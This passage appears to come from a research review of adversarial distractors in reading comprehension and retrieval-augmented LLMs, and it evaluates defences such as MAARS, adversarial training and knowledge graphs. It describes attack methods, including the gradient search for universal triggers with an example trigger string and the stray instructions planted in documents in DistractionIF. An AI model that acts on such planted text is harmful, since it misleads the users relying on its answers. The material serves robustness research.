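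Chen and Durrett reach a more favourable verdict, that their system has the best overall result in the literature. They base it on "overall" scores of 65.8 on AddSent and 72.8 on AddOneSent, compared with KAR's 60.1 and 72.3. Those scores cannot follow Jia and Liang's protocol. If the system averages 47.1 on 787 of the 1,000 questions, it can reach at most

0.787 × 47.1 + 0.213 × 100 = 58.4

over all of them, even with perfect answers to the rest. The overall scores probably include clean copies of the altered passages. If KAR's developers followed the original protocol, KAR is still ahead on both attacks.

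The system's performance on unfamiliar text is better evidence that it learned something general. With no further training, it scored 38.4 on questions about school textbooks, compared with BERT's 25.3. It also scored 2.1 points higher than BERT on questions from Google searches and 1.0 higher on biomedical questions, but 0.4 lower on news questions.

### Refusing when a part does not match

The alignment also shows when an answer is doubtful. Chen and Durrett tried a strict rule that a phrase containing a name can match only a phrase with exactly the same name, whereas Zhou and colleagues' entity constraint learns how much each conflict should count. Under the strict rule, the system found an acceptable alignment for only 60 percent of the AddOneSent questions, but on those its score rose from 62.8 to 71.4. The system refused some questions unnecessarily because no chain of links led from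 the matching name to the answer.

Under a more flexible rule, the system refuses to answer if the weakest match in an alignment falls too far below the best match available for that question. With the same share of questions answered, this rule did slightly better than the rule about names, and it also works for questions without names. BERT's confidence was a poor guide by comparison. Under attack, its most confident answers were very often wrong, perhaps because the distractors most similar to the question also produce the highest confidence.

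Verb matches were less reliable than noun phrase matches. In one case the system scored a match between two verbs so highly that it had to align "Luther's 95 Theses" with "Jeff Dean". Chen and Durrett suggest training verb matching separately, on other data. Zhou and colleagues' verb constraint had also proved weak.

### Universal triggers

MAARS and the alignment system were also tested against universal triggers, which do not imitate the question. A universal trigger is a fixed string of words that misleads a reader on many passages. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) made one for each of four question types. The string for questions that begin with "where" is "; : ' where new york may area where they", and it is meant to make the reader answer "new york" whatever the passage says.

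The search starts with the planted answer and repeats "the" in the other positions. It adds the string to a batch of passages and calculates the gradient g of the error, here meaning how far the reader is from giving the planted answer. Replacing a word with vector e by one with vector e′ changes the error by approximately

(e′ − e) · g,

so the search tries the words for which this is lowest. It repeats the process over many batches until the string works for questions in general. Because it replaces the words separately, the result is nonsense, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes later work that generates the whole phrase at once to make it more natural.

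The strings made BiDAF return exactly the planted answer to 32 percent of "why" questions and 44 to 48 percent of the other three types. The strings rely on the type of answer a question calls for. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its first word, such as "who?", the attack succeeded 96 percent of the time for "why" and every time for the other three types. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the string worked just as well.

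The table gives F1 scores for passages that contain a trigger. The BiDAF results come from Majumder and colleagues, and the BERT results come from Chen and Durrett, who used a smaller set of questions.

| Question | BiDAF | BiDAF with MAARS | BERT | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 74.4 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 82.7 |
| When | 80.1 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| Where | 63.5 | 68.8 | 75.8 | 81.4 |
| Why | 51.9 | 51.6 | 59.7 | 71.3 |

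MAARS changes the score by between −0.3 and +5.3 points, far less than its 24-point gain on AddSent. The 0.3-point loss on "why" questions is not meaningful because the development set has only 155 of them, so 0.3 points is less than one answer.

The attack seems to have done little damage in the first place, so the small gains do not show that counting names fails against triggers. If BiDAF had answered 48.3 percent of "who" questions with the planted name, as it did for Wallace and colleagues, its score could not have been above 51.7, but it was 74.4. This is probably because Majumder and colleagues used a version of BiDAF that also takes the letters of each word as input. Wallace and colleagues' "who" string succeeded only 15.4 percent of the time against a version like that. Without clean scores for each question type, one can't tell how much MAARS could have recovered.

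The alignment system has a clearer result. Triggers lowered its score by 2.0 to 5.6 points, compared with 8.3 to 16.8 for BERT. A string of unrelated words matches few parts of a question well, so requiring a match for every part should help against triggers as well as distractors. However, Majumder and colleagues report that the triggers did not hurt their copy of BERT at all. Durrett worked on both papers, but neither paper explains the difference, which could come from the choice of strings or their position in the passage.

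### What AddSent changes

MAARS does so well on AddSent because of the kinds of changes that attack makes. The table compares Jia and Liang's count of the changes in 100 successful distractors with what Wang and Bansal's WordNet marks, KAR's links, Zhou and colleagues' constraints, and MAARS can each detect.

| Change | Distractors out of 100 | WordNet marks | KAR's links | Constraints | MAARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
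| Name | 75 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number or date | 17 | No | No | Dates, at least | Only inside a name |
| Antonym | 33 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The counts overlap, but a perfect comparison of names would miss only 25 of the 100 distractors, whereas a perfect list of antonyms would miss 67. The gains rank the same way, at about 2 points for WordNet marks and more than 20 for MAARS.

The crowdworkers also changed seven of the sentences while correcting the grammar. One change turned a question about the "Kalven Report" into a sentence about "the statement Kalven cited". The name "Kalven" is still present, so it would add to a count of words the distractor shares with the question.

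### Whether the defence reverses the attack's recipe

These figures support a serious objection to the knowledge defences. AddSent follows a published recipe of name, number and antonym swaps, so the designers of a defence know in advance what kind of change almost every distractor will contain. Wang and Bansal say that they added word relations to deal with AddSent's changes of meaning, such as antonyms. If a defence looks for changed names and antonyms, its score may show only that it can detect the swaps in AddSent's recipe.

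Majumder and colleagues argue that if counting names achieves such large gains, a complex learned defence with similar gains may be doing little more than that. They conclude that the existing attacks are too weak and narrow to distinguish good defences from bad ones.

SQuAD also makes name matching easier than it would be elsewhere, because its crowdworkers could see the passage as they wrote their questions and often copied the form of a name used there. Tran and colleagues note that in four of the five other datasets they tested, including one of real search queries, people wrote the questions without reference to the passage. Someone who has not seen the text may well use a nickname or an abbreviation, and MAARS would then find no match in the correct sentence.

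The reply to the objection is that names and antonyms also affect the meaning of ordinary sentences. A sentence about NBC does not answer a question about ABC, whoever wrote it, and a reader that notices this is reading better. There is some evidence that people make the same changes without being told to. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the unanswerable questions that crowdworkers had written for SQuAD 2.0. In 21 the writer had swapped a name, number or date, and in 20 they had used an antonym. *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) models new questions on these human-written ones, using the same two kinds of swap.

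But 52 of the 100 questions used something else. Nine added or removed a negation. Fifteen asked about something incompatible with the passage, such as which service a broadcaster gave away "unconditionally", when the passage says it waived the charge for customers with certain packages. Another 24 asked for a fact the passage did not give, and four set a condition that nothing in the passage met. The remaining seven of the 100 turned out to have an answer. Comparing names and looking up antonyms would therefore cover less than half of what these writers did. They were also trying to mislead a machine, so ordinary text may differ.

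Replacing a word with its antonym does not always change a question's answer. The 2023 method does not alter questions such as "How big are ostrich eggs?", because "How small are ostrich eggs?" has the same answer. A rule that treats every antonym as a conflict would reject the right sentence in such cases.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also measured how much easier unanswerable questions are when they are made with AddSent's swaps than when crowdworkers write them. They trained and tested three systems on the swapped questions, and then on the crowdworkers' questions. The best system scored 89.6 on the swapped questions and 67.6 on the crowdworkers'. Evidently, a system can learn the swaps well and still have trouble with the wider range of differences that people produce.

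A defence can also search for distractors without being designed for a particular kind of change. *EXCISE* (2026), which works on medical questions, blocks the sentence whose removal most weakens the model's current decision.

Some attacks leave names unchanged, so how well name matching works depends heavily on how the distractors are written. Marcus reviewed 100 errors, caused mostly by distractors that GPT-3.5 had written, and found that 29 involved a distractor that kept some of the question's nouns. Tran and colleagues' negation attack lowered the scores of all three models they tested by 57 to 61 points. Many of those errors were refusals, which MAARS does not address. But if a distractor repeated every name in the question and the correct sentence contained fewer of them, MAARS would choose the distractor's answer for its higher name count, even where the reader had ranked the correct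 answer first.

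## Distractors and their remedies in large language models

Most of the readers discussed so far pick a span from one short passage. People now put such questions mainly to large language models, which answer in their own words and often work from several documents that a search system has found, an arrangement known as retrieval-augmented generation. Distractors then appear without an attacker, because the search returns text that resembles the question, and some of that text doesn't answer it.

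### AddSent scores since 2025

Searches turn up no AddSent or AddOneSent score from 2025 or 2026 for a large language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used Jia and Liang's distractors and plotted the scores of three model sizes against their scores on ordinary SQuAD. One reason for the lack of newer results may be that the attack has become too easy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Distraction* that distractors written from a fixed template have limited effect on current models. The researchers instead use the model's behaviour to guide a search for distracting text, and have a language model check that the correct answer stays the same. These distractors lower scores by about 45 percent on average.

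Smaller reading models without a defence are still vulnerable to AddSent. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, tested RoBERTa-base on the five kinds of added text that an earlier team assembled in 2020. The model scored 89.9 on clean passages, 71.1 on AddSent and between 73.7 and 86.2 on the other four.

They argue that a model becomes less robust if training adjusts only a small set of its weights, a common way to save memory with large models. The scores on these attacks don't clearly support this. With LoRA, the best known of these methods, RoBERTa's average score under attack was up to 2.2 points lower than after full training. But its clean score was lower by slightly more, so the gap between clean and attacked scores was no larger.

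*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports much higher AddSent scores after adversarial training. The base version of ELECTRA rose from 68.9 to 88.4 exact match, and its clean score rose from 85.5 to 90.0. These results may be inflated, because AddSent is a test set and the training mixture includes 1,779 of its examples, almost exactly half of the published file. The paper does not explain how training and test examples were kept apart. Since the file holds several distractors for many questions, even a random split would put some questions in both the training and test sets.

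The mixture has 10,570 clean examples, as many as there are questions in SQuAD's development set. If the model trained on those questions, that would explain why its clean score rose when distractor training usually lowers it, but not why a smaller ELECTRA's clean score fell by 15 points after similar training. The experiment also does not test the model on any attack that was absent from its training.

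### Three meanings of "distractor"

Papers on large language models use the word "distractor" for three things. The first is false or irrelevant evidence, such as a document about another person with the same name. The second is an irrelevant task, such as a mathematics problem hidden in the text, which the model starts to solve. The third is an instruction left in a document, such as "Output as JSON" in a text that the user only wants translated.

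Only false or irrelevant evidence closely resembles AddSent, because in both cases the model has to decide which statement answers the question. With a hidden task or instruction, it has to decide what the user asked for. Knowing that "domestic" and "foreign" are opposites could help the model judge evidence but not identify the user's request, so results on hidden tasks and instructions provide little information about the knowledge defence.

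### How much misleading documents cost

*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) gave GPT-4 questions that require several facts, along with fake paragraphs that supported a different chain of reasoning. Two fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 from 87.1 to 79.9, and four lowered it from 91.1 to 77.0. The test had only 250 examples, but the losses are large for one of the strongest models at the time.

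A small amount of misleading text can cause most of the loss in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) filled long inputs with distractors and varied the share that were hard to tell from real evidence. With inputs of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the small model Llama-3.2-1B answered 55.5 percent of the questions correctly when all the distractors were easy, and 35.0 percent when 1 percent of them were hard. Raising the share of hard distractors from 1 to 80 percent lowered accuracy by only another 11 percentage points.

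The broadest test is NoisyBench, which Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in the Noise*. Its eleven datasets cover answering from documents, reasoning, tool use, and alignment, including social bias. Each of its 2,766 questions appears in four settings: without a distractor, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a "hard negative", a text that looks relevant but doesn't help to answer the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives for most datasets, and further checks removed those that changed the answer or gave it away. The three document datasets already had hard negatives.

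Those three datasets are the closest to AddSent. The table gives averages over them, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64.8 | 58.1 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 49.4 | 18.4 |

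Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best clean score but loses 34 points to hard negatives, more than twice as many as gpt-oss-120b. A high clean score therefore still doesn't guarantee robustness, just as it didn't in 2017. The effect also varies widely between datasets. Hard negatives lowered Gemini's score from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, but only from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA, a set of difficult search questions. The table doesn't cover the stronger models that have since replaced all of these.

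The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80 percent, is the fall in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average over all eleven datasets, from 32.4 to 6.3. Lee, Jo and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero pulls down sharply, and this model scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests. With an ordinary average, the fall would be from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45 percent.

They also sorted the distractors by similarity to the question. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the model's written reasoning grew longer. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning does not seem to come simply from having more to read. AddSent's distractors also resemble the question and lower accuracy.

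### Prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Lee, Jo and colleagues then compared several remedies on three open models. The simplest was a prompt that helps the model find relevant material in a large collection of text. They also tried three methods of context engineering, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt or keeps notes on what has worked. These methods did little to improve the results. They sometimes removed information that the task required, and the model doing the rewriting was also exposed to the distractors.

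For training, they built NoisyInstruct, a dataset that adds a distractor, a helpful hint, both or neither to questions on mathematics, code, science, conversation and safety. The full set has 4.5 million examples, and smaller versions have 4,500, 45,000 and 450,000.

One group of models learned from NoisyInstruct by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given response. Here the response contained the answer and its supporting information. This method is the closest to training BERT on AddSentDiverse.

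Another group used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and receives a reward for good ones. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, generates several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The basic reward depends mainly on the final answer. The model earns an additional reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward, for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. Another model checks this part against the correct source and scores it 1 or 0.

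The next table shows the results with hard negatives, again as an average over the three document datasets.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 18.4 | 48.3 |
| Prompt | 27.7 | 17.1 | 52.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.4 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward | 27.4 | 36.1 | 51.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer and evidence rewards | 29.7 | 32.7 | 53.2 |

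Qwen3-30B starts at 48.3 here, but it scored 30.6 in the benchmark. The paper does not explain the difference, so scores can be safely compared only within each table.

Reinforcement learning with both rewards adds 3.2, 14.3 and 4.9 points. For Qwen3-30B, the prompt alone does almost as well. The evidence reward improves on the answer reward for the two Qwen models but not for the DeepSeek model. Lee, Jo and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion because they average over all eleven datasets, and some of the largest gains are on other datasets. With hard negatives, Qwen3-4B's score rises from 20.8 to 36.8 on graduate-level science questions and from 14.4 to 25.5 on competition mathematics.

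Some of this improvement may come from better reasoning in general, since they report that the evidence reward also improves performance without distractors. One of their averages appears to be wrong. They give Qwen3-4B's average score with random documents after training with both rewards as 55.5, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.6, which reduces the improvement from 55 percent to 25 percent.

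The failure of supervised fine-tuning is the most surprising result, because training on distractors had worked so well for BERT. Lee, Jo and colleagues attribute the failure to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. The choice of target responses may also have contributed, because these models solve problems by writing out long reasoning, and training them to produce an answer with its source could have disrupted that process.

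Other results suggest that the problem is this way of fine-tuning rather than fine-tuning in general. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on distracting passages considerably improved even Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that training aimed at the distractors helped. *Seirênes* (2026) uses adversarial self-play, in which the distractions change as training proceeds. This resembles the repeated search for misleading text that an earlier team used to train BERT.

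### Whether the gains carry over to new distractors

Every kind of distractor tested in *Lost in the Noise* also appears in training. The training set, NoisyInstruct, contains random documents, random chats and hard negatives, the same three kinds as the benchmark. Its documents and questions come from different sources than the benchmark's, which prevents a model from memorising the test.

Even the sources of the benchmark and NoisyInstruct are not fully separate. The benchmark takes its chats from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the collection behind NoisyInstruct also draws partly on WildChat. Lee, Jo and colleagues checked for shared items and found none.

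The hard negatives in the three document datasets come closest to an unseen attack, because they belong to the original benchmarks, whereas a language model wrote the ones used in training. The gains of 3.2, 14.3 and 4.9 points are therefore the best evidence that the training carries over to new distractors, though two of the three are small. Training with only random documents and testing with hard negatives would be a stricter test, similar to how Zhou and colleagues left one kind of alteration out of the training data.

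### Hidden tasks and stray instructions

Training can make models much more robust to the other two kinds of distractor. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) hid unrelated problems in prompts. Their defence, which combines supervised fine-tuning with training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, improved robustness by more than 50 points on difficult attacks. This is further evidence that supervised fine-tuning can work, although a mathematics problem in the middle of another task is probably easier to recognise as irrelevant than a false statement about the task's subject.

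*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies stray instructions with a test called DistractionIF. Each example has a main task, such as translation, and a text containing three instruction-like remarks of the kind found in real documents. To pass, the model must do the task, ignore all three remarks and keep the right format.

Larger models often did worse. Without written reasoning, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 37.6 percent for the 235-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models are more inclined to find a purpose in a remark and act on it. Written reasoning made the problem worse in the family's dense models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. It helped in the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters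 at a time. One of these has just 30 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether written reasoning helps.

They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 2,000 new examples. The reward was the share of the five requirements that a response met.

| How the user gives the task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In the same message as the text | 54.0 | 66.0 |
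| In a later message | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| In the system's standing instructions | 60.0 | 75.5 |

The training examples all gave the task and the text in one message, so the gains in the other two rows show that the training also helps with another arrangement. The largest gain is 15.5 points, which the paper calls 15.5 percent. However, the remarks in the training examples were constructed in the same way as those in the test, so the experiment changes where the task appears but not the kind of distractor. Similarly, AddSentPrepend moves AddSent's sentence without changing the template.

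### Entity checks and knowledge graphs

Defences that use explicit knowledge have changed more than adversarial training has. Designers now rarely supply a list of synonyms, and instead use software that identifies names or a knowledge graph, which represents facts as links between entities.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh used names to improve adversarial training on AddSent. For each answer that is a name, date or similar entity, their software finds up to five others of the same type in the passage. If the model gives the correct answer a score S and the other entities scores S₁, S₂ and so on, training minimises

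−log [exp(S) / (exp(S) + Σᵢ exp(Sᵢ))],

together with the usual error. With a score of 5 for the correct year and 4 and 3 for two others, the fraction is 0.67 and the penalty 0.41. Raising the correct score to 7 reduces the penalty to 0.07. The model therefore learns to separate the right entity from its nearest competitors, including any that a distractor introduces.

This version raised AddSent exact match from 88.4 to 89.9 and the clean score from 90.0 to 90.7. The 1.5-point gain on AddSent is close to the two points that Wang and Bansal gained from WordNet features after adversarial training. It may not all come from the entity comparison, because this version also trained on extra examples with substituted names and gave more weight to examples rich in entities. The doubts about the split between training and test data also apply here.

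Knowledge graphs work on the retrieved documents and leave the model unchanged. Liu, Shang and Zhang (2025), in *TruthfulRAG*, have the language model rewrite the documents as triples, each consisting of two entities and the relation between them, such as "New York", "largest city in" and "America". Their system joins the triples into a graph and finds the ten entities and ten relations most similar to those in the question. It then follows links from these entities and scores each path p by

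α × (share of the ten entities in p) + β × (share of the ten relations in p),

where α and β set the importance of each part.

TruthfulRAG's score resembles the name count in MAARS but also includes relations. MAARS requires exact matches, whereas TruthfulRAG compares vectors, so its search for "ABC" could easily select "NBC" as well.

The next step would probably make the system unsuitable as a defence against distractors. It measures the model's uncertainty when it answers from memory alone, H₀, and when it is also given a path, H₁, and keeps the path only if H₁ − H₀ exceeds a threshold. Liu, Shang and Zhang designed this for cases where the documents are right and the model's memory is wrong or out of date, so that the most useful evidence is the evidence that increases the model's uncertainty. But a distractor may also increase it, and a correct sentence that agrees with the model's memory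 would be discarded.

They evaluated the system on questions where the documents contradict the model's memory. The table compares the system with ordinary retrieval and with FaithfulRAG, which has the model identify such contradictions but does not build a graph.

| Model and test | Ordinary retrieval | FaithfulRAG | TruthfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, SQuAD | 73.1 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, four datasets | 68.6 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
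| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD | 68.3 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four datasets | 68.8 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Mistral-7B, SQuAD | 67.2 | 85.7 | 82.7 |
| Mistral-7B, four datasets | 62.2 | 80.7 | 81.3 |

TruthfulRAG scores 8 to 16 points higher than ordinary retrieval on SQuAD, but FaithfulRAG does nearly as well without a graph, and does better with Mistral-7B. TruthfulRAG leads FaithfulRAG by 0.2 to 2.3 points on average across the four datasets, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the model deal with the contradiction rather than from representing the facts as a graph.

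Other systems use graphs in ways closer to filtering. *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses one to select and arrange passages for HotpotQA questions with distractors, so it passes on fewer pieces of text. *ArbGraph* (2026) tries to resolve conflicts between pieces of evidence before the model writes its answer. This is closer to what handling distractors requires, because the false statement conflicts with another document and not necessarily with the model's memory.

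An entity filter has the same limit as MAARS when a misleading text keeps the names. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) tests passages that negate the correct evidence but share nearly all its entities and structure, so an entity filter would not separate them from the evidence. The model may still name the right entity, because the negated passage mentions it. Passages that conflicted with the evidence did more harm, lowering accuracy on medical questions from 35.1 to 22.8 percent, and adversarial passages lowered it to 24.6 percent. These percentages correspond to 20, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 57, so the test may have been very small.

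Searches found no study that compares a knowledge graph or entity filter with a fine-tuned large language model on the same distractors. *TruthfulRAG* includes no fine-tuned model, and *Lost in the Noise* includes no knowledge graph. Wang and Bansal's four-way comparison would fill this gap if it also included types of distractors that were absent from training.

### Using the model as its own filter

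A language model can also judge the documents itself, without a graph or any other external knowledge. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, using the same questions, documents and answering model. In the simplest, the model rates each document's relevance to the question from 0 to 5, and the highest-rated ones go into the prompt.

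With room for three documents, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 56.1 to 63.7 percent on questions with conflicting web evidence. For Llama-3.1-70B the gain was 11.4 points. A more elaborate version adds judgements of how well each document agrees with the others and whether it conflicts with them. It combines them as

0.5r + 0.3u + 0.2c,

where r is relevance, u is consistency and c is an adjusted score for conflicts. Mistral-7B then reached 65.8 percent on the same questions. On a dataset that mixes misinformation with documents about different entities of the same name, however, it scored 18.6 percent, compared with 19.2 for relevance alone. Neither difference is statistically reliable, so checking explicitly for conflicts brought no clear benefit over asking whether a document is relevant.

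The gain from relevance ratings may come more from finding useful evidence than from removing misleading text. Mistral-7B scored 65.8 percent with the first five documents and no filter, higher than its score with the three best-rated documents. When nearly all the documents fitted into the prompt, so that rating could only change their order, Mistral-7B gained just 1.3 points and Llama-3.1-70B 2.1. A clearer test of filtering would leave out low-rated documents even when the prompt had room for them.

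A model's reaction to distractors can also indicate when to doubt its answer. In *CaliDist* (2026), Jawad and Caragea add misleading remarks to classification questions and lower the stated confidence if the model changes its prediction or becomes less certain. This reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 23 to 7 percent. The method doesn't correct answers, but it addresses a problem Chen and Durrett found on AddSent, where BERT was often most confident when it was wrong.

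### What pretraining changes

The argument in 2018 for giving a reading model WordNet was that the model could not learn enough about words from SQuAD alone. That argument is weaker for large language models, which are pretrained on far more text. Diera and Scherp's results suggest that Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has learned to tell antonyms from synonyms. Arguably, then, pretraining now supplies most of the word relations that once came from a database, and the remaining problem is to make the model use them reliably. If so, further training should help more than another list of words. None of the experiments on large models tests this directly, but several are relevant.

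The strongest support comes from *The Curse of Helpfulness*. Su and colleagues took 131 examples on which the largest Qwen3 model had failed and measured how likely smaller Qwen3 models considered the correct and the failed responses. They used perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after the ones before it. A lower perplexity means that the model finds the text more likely. Every model gave the correct responses a lower perplexity than the failed ones. Before training, Qwen3-8B's averages were 4.00 and 5.80. Afterwards they were 3.95 and 5.96, a small change compared with the gains of up to 15.5 points on the test.

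The model thus already assigned a higher probability to the complete correct response than to a distracted one, so training did not have to teach that preference from scratch. The model could still fail because it writes one token at a time. If it begins to follow a stray remark, the rest of the response continues from there.

Su and colleagues also found that the ratio of the two perplexities fell from 2.24 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter model, and they conclude that larger models distinguish less clearly between correct and distracted responses. But the failed responses came from the largest model in the same family, so the larger models may assign them higher probability simply because their own output is similar. Using failures from an unrelated model would separate the two explanations.

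However, this evidence concerns instructions, and obeying a stray remark is not a mistake about what words mean. The results on documents are closer to the question but less conclusive. Random documents contain few misleading near-matches, yet they lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on the document datasets by 16 points. A better list of antonyms is unlikely to prevent that. Reinforcement learning improved all three models on hard negatives without adding a database, which fits the argument, but it may also have taught them new facts or better reasoning. TruthfulRAG's small advantage over FaithfulRAG also fits, although TruthfulRAG's graph contains facts from the documents, not relations between words.

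Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of NoisyInstruct examples with distractors made all three models worse on the document datasets. This counts against any simple version of the argument that the model already has the knowledge and only needs practice in using it. The training method evidently matters as much as the examples.

Pretraining also cannot supply everything that explicit knowledge can. A model may know every common antonym and still not know that two company names refer to the same firm, especially if one name is recent or appears only in private records. A current database would help in such cases.

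AddSent would be a good way to test the argument because the word changes in its distractors are known. One could ask a large language model separately whether "domestic" and "foreign" mean the same, or whether ABC and NBC are the same company, and then give it the passage with the distractor. If it answered the separate questions correctly but still took its answer from the distractor, it would have the knowledge but be failing to use it. Adding the relevant word relations to the prompt should then help less than training the model to compare the distractor with the question.
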